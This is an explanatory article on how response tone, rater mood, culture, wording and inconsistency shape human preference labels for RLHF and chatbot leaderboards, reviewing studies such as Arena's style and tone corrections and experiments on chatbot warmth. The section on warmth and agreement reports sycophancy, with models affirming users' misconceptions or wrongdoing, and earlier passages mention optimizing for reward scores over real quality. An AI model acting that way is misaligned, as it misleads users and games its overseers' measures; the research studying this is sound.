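# How emotion and culture shape human ratings of AI responses, and why their effects are hard to isolate

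## What does a preference label record?

A preference label records that a person judged one of two AI responses to the same prompt to be better. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels in large numbers because much of what people want from a conversation, such as clarity, tact or kindness, has no automatic test. The raters who supply the labels include paid workers, survey participants, and ordinary users who click on the better of two answers. Their choices help determine how the next model writes, and public leaderboards use the same kind of choice to rank models.

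A rater's choice between two responses depends on their content and emotional tone, the rater's mood and culture, and the wording of the question. The label records only which response the rater chose, so researchers have to infer from it how much each factor contributed.

Training on such labels is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most providers still depend on it heavily, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Some developers now do without new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a scoring model that others had already trained to judge open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists. The new model then picks up whatever preferences the scoring model learned from its own training data.

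### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that their father died on Tuesday and asks what to do about his bank account. One reply offers condolences, tells the user that very little has to happen this week, and then lists the steps: get the death certificate, notify the bank, and ask which documents it needs. The other reply gives only the same steps. A rater sees both side by side and picks the warm one. The resulting label consists of the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

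Developers often discard some of the information that raters give them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system at Anthropic in which raters could mark how strongly they preferred a response. The team dropped every comparison at the weakest setting and gave all the others equal weight. The remaining data therefore didn't show whether a rater found the warm reply far better or only somewhat better, and it excluded judgments from raters who saw almost no difference. A preference label is also purely relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, so both could be bad.

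The standard reference for the rest of the path is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI built it with about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine model responses to each of a further set of prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how much raters would like that response.

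In the last stage, no human judged the responses. The language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score can produce responses that score well without being good. The reward model thus stands in for the raters on prompts that no rater ever saw. If it learned to score condolences highly from comparisons like the one above, it may also give high scores to condolences in a reply about a lost parking permit.

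Direct preference optimization, a popular method, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, but it still uses the same formula to turn choices into scores.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, r_A and r_B are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the warm reply scores 1.5 and the plain one 0.5, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the warm reply 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50, and a gap of 2 gives 88. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Comparisons can therefore reveal only the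 differences between scores, not their absolute level (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the known choices and searching for scores that make them probable. Each label adds a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if a rater picks the warm reply and 1.31 if the rater picks the plain one, so picking the plain reply changes the scores more.

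The formula can predict a crowd's choices well. Bai and colleagues found that when reward models were trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the preference rates implied by their score gaps closely matched raters' actual choices. But very different crowds can produce the same rate. A 73% preference for a warm reply over a plain one could come from 100 people who would each choose the warm reply about three times in four, or from 73 people who would always choose it and 27 who never would. With one label from each person, the fitted gap is 1 in both cases, so the score can't be used to tell the crowds apart. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture to accompany the textbook, Lambert says this one number has to reflect honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology, the rater's culture and the interface.

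### Three assumptions

Treating labels as evidence of what people want requires three assumptions, set out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The first is that the rater has a preference between the two responses. The second is that the task captures that preference. The third is that combining labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

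All three conditions are reasonable for many comparisons. If one of the replies told the bereaved user to keep spending from the father's account, nearly every rater would reject it, and the few who didn't would probably have misread it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that tasks with clear differences in quality plausibly meet the conditions, but they question whether judgements about values, emotional support or controversial advice do.

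A rater who has never thought about how a machine should address a bereaved person may have no view to report. The rater still has to answer, so they form a view from whatever comes to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Raters sometimes contradict themselves when asked the same question again. A rater with a firm view may also be unable to express it. For example, someone who wants one sentence of sympathy followed by practical steps may have to choose between a reply with a paragraph of sympathy and a reply with none.

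Assuming that disagreement averages out means assuming that it comes from random error. Accidental clicks fall on both sides and cancel out. But if 27 people in 100 sincerely think the plain reply is better, their labels don't cancel out, and the majority outvotes them. Liu and colleagues explain in statistical terms that the basic formula treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism, so it can't represent people who want different things.

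### How much raters disagree, and what it means

Raters often disagree. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. These percentages make raters look more consistent than they are, because two people choosing at random between two options will agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If raters choose each option equally often, 73% raw agreement gives an alpha of about 0.46.

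For decades, researchers in language technology took low agreement between raters as a sign of bad data. They assumed that each item had one correct label, so they took a majority vote and discarded the other labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces how researchers came to treat disagreement as information, and argues that it should also be preserved as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of the title). The paper distinguishes errors, such as sloppiness or misunderstood instructions, from legitimate differences between people, but says that nobody can yet separate the two reliably. It also distinguishes disagreement from ties. Two raters who have no preference between the warm and plain replies agree with each other, but an interface that forbids ties can record them as disagreeing.

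*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that preference labels contain more than error. It examines the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters judged each pair of responses. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even when pairs on which nobody felt strongly were excluded. The paper also sorts samples of the contested pairs by cause. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and prompts open to more than one sensible interpretation accounted for about another fifth. More than 75% of the disagreements involved personal taste or an unclear prompt.

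Those shares are rough. When three authors independently sorted 50 fresh pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the causes was moderate, at just under 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure. The categories also describe prompts and responses, for example as too long, badly formatted or factually wrong. A rater's mood leaves no trace in either, so a study of this design could hardly have found its effect. The study's result for reward models is firmer. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes still gave its favoured response a 66% chance of winning on average. The gaps between the two responses' scores were also much the same whether raters diverged or agreed.

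### Four ways to prefer the plain reply

If a second rater, unlike the first, picks the plain reply to the bereaved user, there are at least four possible explanations.

Raters may disagree because they hold different values. Some people think condolences from a machine are a pretence and a grieving person deserves better, while others think it is rude for anyone, even a machine, not to acknowledge a death. Two such raters could discuss the question at length and still disagree.

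A rater may also understand the question differently. Bai and colleagues asked for the more "helpful and honest" response and mostly let raters decide what that meant. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who takes it to mean informative might like the warm reply better but still choose the plain one because it gives the same information in fewer words. Clearer questions seem to reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time, while raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Part of the disagreement over the single preference was probably about what to count and how much, but the figures can't show whether raters had misunderstood one another's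 criteria or weighed them differently.

The label may also reflect the rater's mood. A rater may find the condolences cloying at the end of a long shift and kind the next morning. Or the rater may have been careless and clicked the left-hand reply without reading to the end.

All four raters leave the same label, but a developer should respond differently to each, by representing both values, rewriting the instructions, asking again on another day, or discarding the answer. One common statistical refinement gives each rater a number, β, that multiplies the score gap between the replies. At β = 0.2, the gap of 1 shrinks to 0.2 and the predicted preference for warmth falls from 73% to 55%. This is a fair description of a rater who hardly reads the replies, but not of one who objects to machine condolences on principle. The model uses one ranking for all raters, so it can represent that objection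 only as unreliability.

### Traits, states and distortions

Some of these influences are rater traits, which are fairly stable characteristics such as culture, values or personality. Others are rater states, which are passing conditions such as mood, fatigue or distress. A rater who objects to machine condolences on principle will probably object again next month, but one who objected because they were tired may not. Carelessness can be a trait or a state, since some people always hurry and others do so only occasionally. Asking the same person again later helps to tell traits from states, but it won't uncover every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will easily pass a consistency check.

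A rater's stable traits and temporary states can each inform a judgement or distort it. Always picking the longer reply is a stable habit, but few people would defend it as a view about how to treat the bereaved. Grief is a temporary state, yet a rater who buried a parent last month may know better than the other raters how a bare list of steps reads in the week of a funeral.

Whether an influence distorts a judgement or forms part of it depends on what the label is for. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the prompt's writer wanted, and acknowledged that the contractors, who were not the writers, could get it wrong. By that standard, a calm rater's judgement may be the distorted one, because the rater is too comfortable to notice what the plain reply leaves out. But if the label is meant to record the rater's own taste, the calm rater's choice is sound. Anthropic's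 set-up adds a complication, because raters there wrote the prompts as well as judging the replies. A low mood could therefore affect both the conversation and the rating of it, which statisticians call confounding.

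## How does the emotional tone of a response affect its ratings?

The emotional tone of a response is the feeling its wording conveys, such as sympathy, excitement or irritation. Tone can affect a rating in two ways. A rater may choose the warm reply to the bereaved user because they think a grieving person deserves sympathy. The condolences may also make the reply's list of steps seem clearer and its advice about the bank more reliable, even though the plain reply contains the same list.

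### The halo effect and the affect heuristic

Psychologists call this spread of a good impression from one quality to others the halo effect. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. In one he was warm and friendly, and in the other he was cold and distant. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating, even though his face and accent were the same in both.

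The students didn't notice that their feelings about the man had influenced their ratings. Those who saw the cold version said their dislike of him hadn't affected their view of his accent, and mistakenly thought the accent was part of why they disliked him. If raters of AI responses are no better at observing their own judgement, telling them to ignore tone or asking them to explain their choices may not help much. The experiment had no neutral version, so it's unclear whether warmth raised the ratings or coldness lowered them.

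In *The Affect Heuristic* (2002), Paul Slovic and colleagues made the related argument that people often answer a hard question, such as how dangerous a technology is, by consulting their feelings about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Part of their evidence was that people who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe, even though a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. In experiments that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others published in 2000, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits then judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. Time pressure strengthened the link between judgements of risk and benefit.

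A rater might need an hour to check whether a reply gives correct advice about a dead man's bank account, but only a second to notice that one reply feels kinder. If raters use that feeling as a shortcut, giving them more time and better ways to check should weaken the influence of tone. A halo effect may be harder to remove, because Nisbett and Wilson's students were swayed even though they already had everything they needed to judge an accent.

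### Correcting a leaderboard for style

The largest collection of evidence about tone in AI responses comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Its users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena then ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a single score instead of scoring each response.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate what an answer contained from how it looked. They added a term for style to the formula:

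P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γz)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths, divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

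Suppose one model beats another 73% of the time, a gap of 1, and its answers are longer by a z of 0.2. If γ were 1.5, length would account for 0.3 of the gap. The remaining 0.7 corresponds to a win rate of 67%, the formula's estimate of how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. The regression can estimate γ because the difference in length varies between contests. If models tend to win more often when their answer is longer, the regression attributes those extra wins to length.

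Li and colleagues corrected model rankings for response length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had a far larger effect than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

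### Correcting it for tone

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a post from 22 April 2025, extended the method to tone. The team used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-category scale from very negative to very positive. They instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and any good or bad news in the subject matter. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" covered anger, sarcasm and strong dismissal. The team also counted emojis.

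When the regression included tone, emojis and the earlier style features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version of Llama to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Llama model's drop is consistent with a developer being able to gain votes through presentation, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from tone.

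The estimated coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive tone and −0.026 for neutral tone, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference, at −0.004. When LMArena removed length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for very positive tone rose to 0.042 and that for neutral tone fell to −0.046. So very positive answers also tended to have the length and formatting that voters liked, and leaving those features out inflated the estimated effect of tone.

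The win rates look much more dramatic. LMArena calculated how often an answer with one tone beat an answer with another:

| Tone of the answer | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
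| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these percentages don't account for which models wrote the answers. LMArena observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. Recent models are also usually more capable, so some of the positive answers probably won because a better model wrote them. The regression removes much of this problem by comparing each model with its own usual performance. Its coefficients can't be converted directly into win rates because they are on a different scale, but they give a better idea of how the effect of tone compares with that of length.

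The regression still can't show that tone caused the votes. LMArena acknowledged that its analysis was observational and that positive tone might go together with better answers. Its example of a negative tone is a reply to a riddle about how many sisters a girl called Sally has. The reply scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then gives the answer as seven instead of one. A voter might have rejected it for the scolding, the wrong answer or both. Li and colleagues had similarly warned that correcting for length can remove some of the quality the leaderboard is supposed to measure, because a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials.

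### When users want to be insulted

Users didn't always prefer the more cheerful answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggested that some users had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me" or "Make fun of me". A chatbot that answers such a prompt with polite encouragement hasn't done what the user asked.

In these cases the prompt affects both the tone of the answers and the standard the user judges them by. The same sarcastic paragraph could win a vote after "Roast me" and lose one after a question about a bereavement, so a single coefficient for very negative tone averages opposite effects. This may be why the coefficient was close to zero (−0.003).

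The explanation is plausible, but LMArena didn't report testing it, for instance by recalculating the win rates without requests for insults. Some very negative answers may instead have won because they corrected a mistake that a friendlier answer accepted. In the post's example of a very negative answer, the user asks when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot bluntly replies that this never happened and is impossible.

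In a preliminary economic analysis of Arena votes, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found that users' tastes varied significantly, mainly over features such as tone, readability, length and formatting. With a 64% win rate for very positive answers, many users could still consistently prefer a neutral tone.

LMArena planned to add the tone correction to every category of its leaderboard soon after the April 2025 post. It is unclear whether the site still uses it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many changes of method between July 2025 and October 2026, but none that mention tone. The broader style correction has remained in use. In August 2025, Arena explained in the changelog that the search leaderboard would use the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there, which implies that other leaderboards corrected for style by default. In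 2026, the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from the published style-controlled data, and Arena added it. In May 2026, Arena also introduced corrections for a tendency to favour the answer on the left and for an advantage that models had when the earlier part of a conversation came from the same company.

### Experiments that change the warmth of a chatbot

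Randomly assigning the tone each person sees can rule out better models or easier questions as explanations for the result. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, came close to this with 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles. Of these, 58 talked to a chatbot whose instructions set its warmth and its competence at minimal, medium or maximal levels. Each of the 58 rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after each of the nine combinations.

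Moving from minimal to medium warmth raised the chatbot's rated usefulness by 0.67 points and trust in it by 0.54. Moving from minimal to medium competence had a much larger effect, raising usefulness by 2.56 points and trust by 1.97. Maximal warmth brought little or no further gain, with usefulness 0.53 points higher than at minimal warmth.

The halo effect would predict that a warm chatbot seems more useful. But the instructions governed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the warm chatbot may have given information that people found more useful. The experiment shows that telling a chatbot to be warmer can raise its ratings, but not that tone alone was responsible.

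The other 57 participants used a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Participants rated the chatbot 0.75 points more useful when its cognitive empathy was medium rather than minimal. Affective empathy had no significant effect on ratings of usefulness or trust, although it made the chatbot seem more human. A reply that recognises why the bereaved user is worried about the bank account might therefore seem more useful than one that only expresses sorrow.

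### Warmth or agreement?

Warm answers often take the user's side as well. If a user describes a quarrel with a sister, a warm chatbot may say that the quarrel sounds painful and that the user did nothing wrong. A rater who likes the answer could be responding to the sympathy or to the agreement. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analyzed about 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They used a language model to identify how the two responses in each pair differed, and estimated which differences predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception over a correct one. The analysis of the comparisons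 has the same weakness as Arena's, because answers that agree with users may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied agreement and warmth separately. They took four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In one experiment, 804 Americans each imagined being one of the posters and read a single reply. The reply either affirmed or disapproved of what the poster had done, and its style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

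The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explains how they kept other differences small. They used GPT-4o's original replies as the affirming ones, and GPT-4o then wrote disapproving versions in the same style, using the human commenters' arguments. Finally, it rewrote every reply in the tone of a close friend without changing the content.

Participants rated the affirming replies 0.64 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97). The warm style had no significant effect on rated quality. However, affirmation increased moral trust, the belief that the chatbot was honest and well-meaning, by less when the reply was warm. This interaction was −0.57, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero. The preprint instead reports −0.57 for willingness to use the chatbot again and −0.63 for moral trust. In both versions, warmth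 had a clearer effect on how people saw the chatbot than on how they rated its reply.

Because people were randomly assigned to read one reply or the other, this is good evidence that being told one was right causes higher ratings. The result also held in a live experiment, in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, and people rated the affirming chatbot 0.46 points higher in quality. But neither experiment had a neutral reply as a baseline (Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval), so the difference could come from pleasure at being affirmed, annoyance at being criticised, or both.

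The lack of an effect of warmth on quality is weaker evidence. The interval around the effect of affirmation extends about a third of a point in each direction, and the estimate for warmth was probably no more precise, so a small effect could have been missed. Each person also saw only one reply. People may find nothing wrong with a neutral answer when they read it alone, but notice its flatness when they see it next to a warm one, as on Arena.

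The experiments may also have compared different ranges of warmth. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth helped when compared with a chatbot instructed to show as little of it as possible, but that raising it from medium to maximal did little. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the neutral replies came from GPT-4o in its ordinary, fairly polite style. Perhaps coldness lowers ratings considerably and warmth beyond ordinary politeness adds little. Researchers could test this by having raters judge cold, polite and very warm versions of the same answer, both singly and side by side.

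In another experiment from the same paper, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the neutral-style replies, all written by an AI, and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People who thought the author was human rated the quality 0.64 points higher and their moral trust in the author 1.09 points higher. The words were identical, so the difference must have come from what readers believed about the author.

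### Support that people did and did not choose

In that experiment, the researchers decided what people believed about the source. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the beliefs and preferences people already had. Earlier research had often found that people rate short empathic messages from AI above those from humans. A meta-analysis that the paper cites put the advantage at 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in most of that research, participants didn't know who had written the messages and couldn't choose the source.

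Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, and told them which partner they had. They chatted by text for five minutes. Both the AI and human partners were instructed to be supportive and empathetic. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the main analysis combined 944 people from the two.

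Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.95) than those who got a human did. They also reported 1.22 points more satisfaction. People who had chosen a human didn't rate the AI's empathy significantly higher than a human's. They were 0.52 points more satisfied with the AI, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments.

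Shi and colleagues had a language model score the empathy of the AI's messages in each conversation, to check whether the AI had been more empathetic to people who were pleased to be talking to it. The scores were practically the same whether or not the person had chosen AI (P = 0.98). This suggests that people with different preferences experienced similar messages differently, although a single automatic empathy score could miss other differences, such as how well the AI's questions fitted the story.

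Because the researchers randomly assigned partners, the experiments provide causal evidence about the effect of talking to an AI instead of a human stranger. The randomisation was imperfect because the system moved people to the AI if it couldn't find them a human within three minutes, and a technical error disrupted the assignment of some late participants in the first experiment. The researchers also excluded more conversations with humans than with AI, often because one person had sent too few messages, but including those conversations didn't change the results substantially. Even perfect randomisation couldn't have isolated the effect of tone, because AI and human partners also differ in speed and fluency.

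Participants chose for themselves between AI and a human. Before the conversation, those who chose AI thought it much less judgemental than a human, and those who chose a human expected more emotional support from one. These beliefs may explain both the choice and the later rating. The experiments therefore show that AI support gets better ratings from people who want it, but not that choosing it makes it seem better. To test that, researchers would have to let some people choose a partner and give others the same partner without asking.

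The preference for AI or human support wasn't entirely stable either. After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. If a developer recruits raters based on whether they like AI support, the rating work might change that preference.

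## How much does one person's judgement change with mood, fatigue and wording?

One person can rate the same AI response very differently on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme case in which someone typed "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that some ratings like these don't reflect any preference.

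According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seem to have had no opinion but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

A constructed preference rests on real considerations, but it can change with the wording. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

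Ghafouri and colleagues add two more kinds of response: measurement artefacts, which come from a faulty task or a misreading of it, and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled. They sorted 44 cases in which one person had given identical replies from the same model ratings at least 15 points apart:

| Kind of response | Example | Ratings by one person | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
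| Non-attitude | A correct answer about burying a geocache | 89 and 15 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a user's political opinion | 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

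These categories are the researchers' interpretations. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk predictably ended up in that category. The 44 cases also don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues' general method is to ask a person what should be the same question twice and compare the answers. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask about another case that involves the same value. They used existing data to check repeated and reworded items.

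### What the inconsistency counts include

The data came from two collections. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated up to four replies at a time. They moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

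Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Imperfect matching explains much of both figures. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 70 had identical prompts but different replies, so the person may have thought one reply was better. Only 65 pairs had the same prompt and reply, and 44 of those also came from the same model.

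Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, which they used to check their results. Four replies to one prompt make six pairs, so the opening prompts of PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply up to about 48,000 pairs of competing replies. If the pool consists largely of these, the 56.4% mostly reflects raters telling better replies from worse ones, as they were asked to do.

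Even the 44 strictest cases may not all come from different occasions. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed people two replies from the same model, and short replies could easily be identical. One of the 44 cases involves the prompt "Do you want to change the topic?" in the middle of a conversation about slavery. The person probably didn't type that in two separate conversations. They may have seen the same reply twice on one screen and assumed the two must differ somehow.

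The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered just three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. In 106 observations, raters also scored that prompt as more harmful, by more than 15 points, but the figure of 240 counts such differences as inconsistencies.

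A stricter count in the same paper gives 78 inconsistencies in 673 observations, or 11.6%. People rated equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart in 47 of 281 observations, and rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392.

The 47 cases are the paper's best evidence that wording matters. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average ratings of the two versions also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, so some raters may have seen a real difference between the first version, which was about ignoring alarms, and the second, which was about maximizing power output. On a pair of harmless questions about bank executives' education, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

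The scale itself may also have confused people. A polite greeting is perfect for what it is but unremarkable, so either 100 or 50 would be a sensible rating. The 10 is harder to explain this way, unless a friendlier greeting appeared beside it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds some noise within each person's ratings because it demands more thought than a simple choice. Such noise matters less for preference labels, which record only which reply is better. Someone who rates both replies 20 points lower on a bad day still prefers the same one.

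### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how consistent each PluriHarms rater was within a theme, such as harm to children. They divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that ratings within a theme vary about as much as randomly selected ones. Most people averaged below 1, so their ratings were somewhat more consistent within themes.

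The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the combined judgement towards leniency rather than just adding harmless noise.

The top of the scale could produce the same pattern. Suppose a strict rater gives three prompts about children 95, 100 and 100. The rater may think the third is much worse than the second but can't score it above 100. A more lenient rater gives the same prompts 20, 50 and 80. The lenient rater counts as less consistent, but may have distinguished the prompts better. Li, Mire and colleagues chose prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so ratings within a theme ought to vary. Comparing each person with their own overall variance corrects for people who use a narrow range throughout,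 but not for people who reach the top of the scale only on harmful themes.

In the paper, keeping only the more consistent half of raters changed the majority harm label for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from each half, checked whether most had rated a prompt above 50, and compared the result with draws from all raters. Using only the less consistent half changed the label for 11 prompts. The paper's most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the label for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to be the sum of both counts, 28 out of 150.

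Even those changes don't show that the excluded raters were wrong. Inconsistency and leniency were closely linked, so the filter removed many lenient raters. Removing them would change the labels even if every rater had been perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Inattention and better noise models

Inattention is a simpler explanation for some of these contradictions, but a few careless raters probably didn't cause them all. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, and that the inconsistencies varied with wording and type of content. Even so, a careful person can misread one item in fifty, and a rating of 15 for a correct answer about geocaching looks more like a slip than a missing opinion.

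Statisticians can already model noisy raters, for example by giving each rater or item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models could fit the data, but argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment, which a single noise model can't provide. If someone chooses the warm reply to the bereaved user on three days out of four, the model might estimate a weak preference for warmth. That estimate is reasonable if the person sometimes cares more about comfort and sometimes more about brevity, but wrong if the choice depended on which reply appeared on the left.

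This argument holds even if the inconsistency figures are too high. Their other reply is that inconsistency tends towards leniency and so doesn't behave like ordinary noise. That reply is weaker because the ceiling could explain the leniency.

### Repeating a choice between two replies

Direct evidence about choices between AI responses is scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies, written with and without personal information, to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had originally called a reply "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better".

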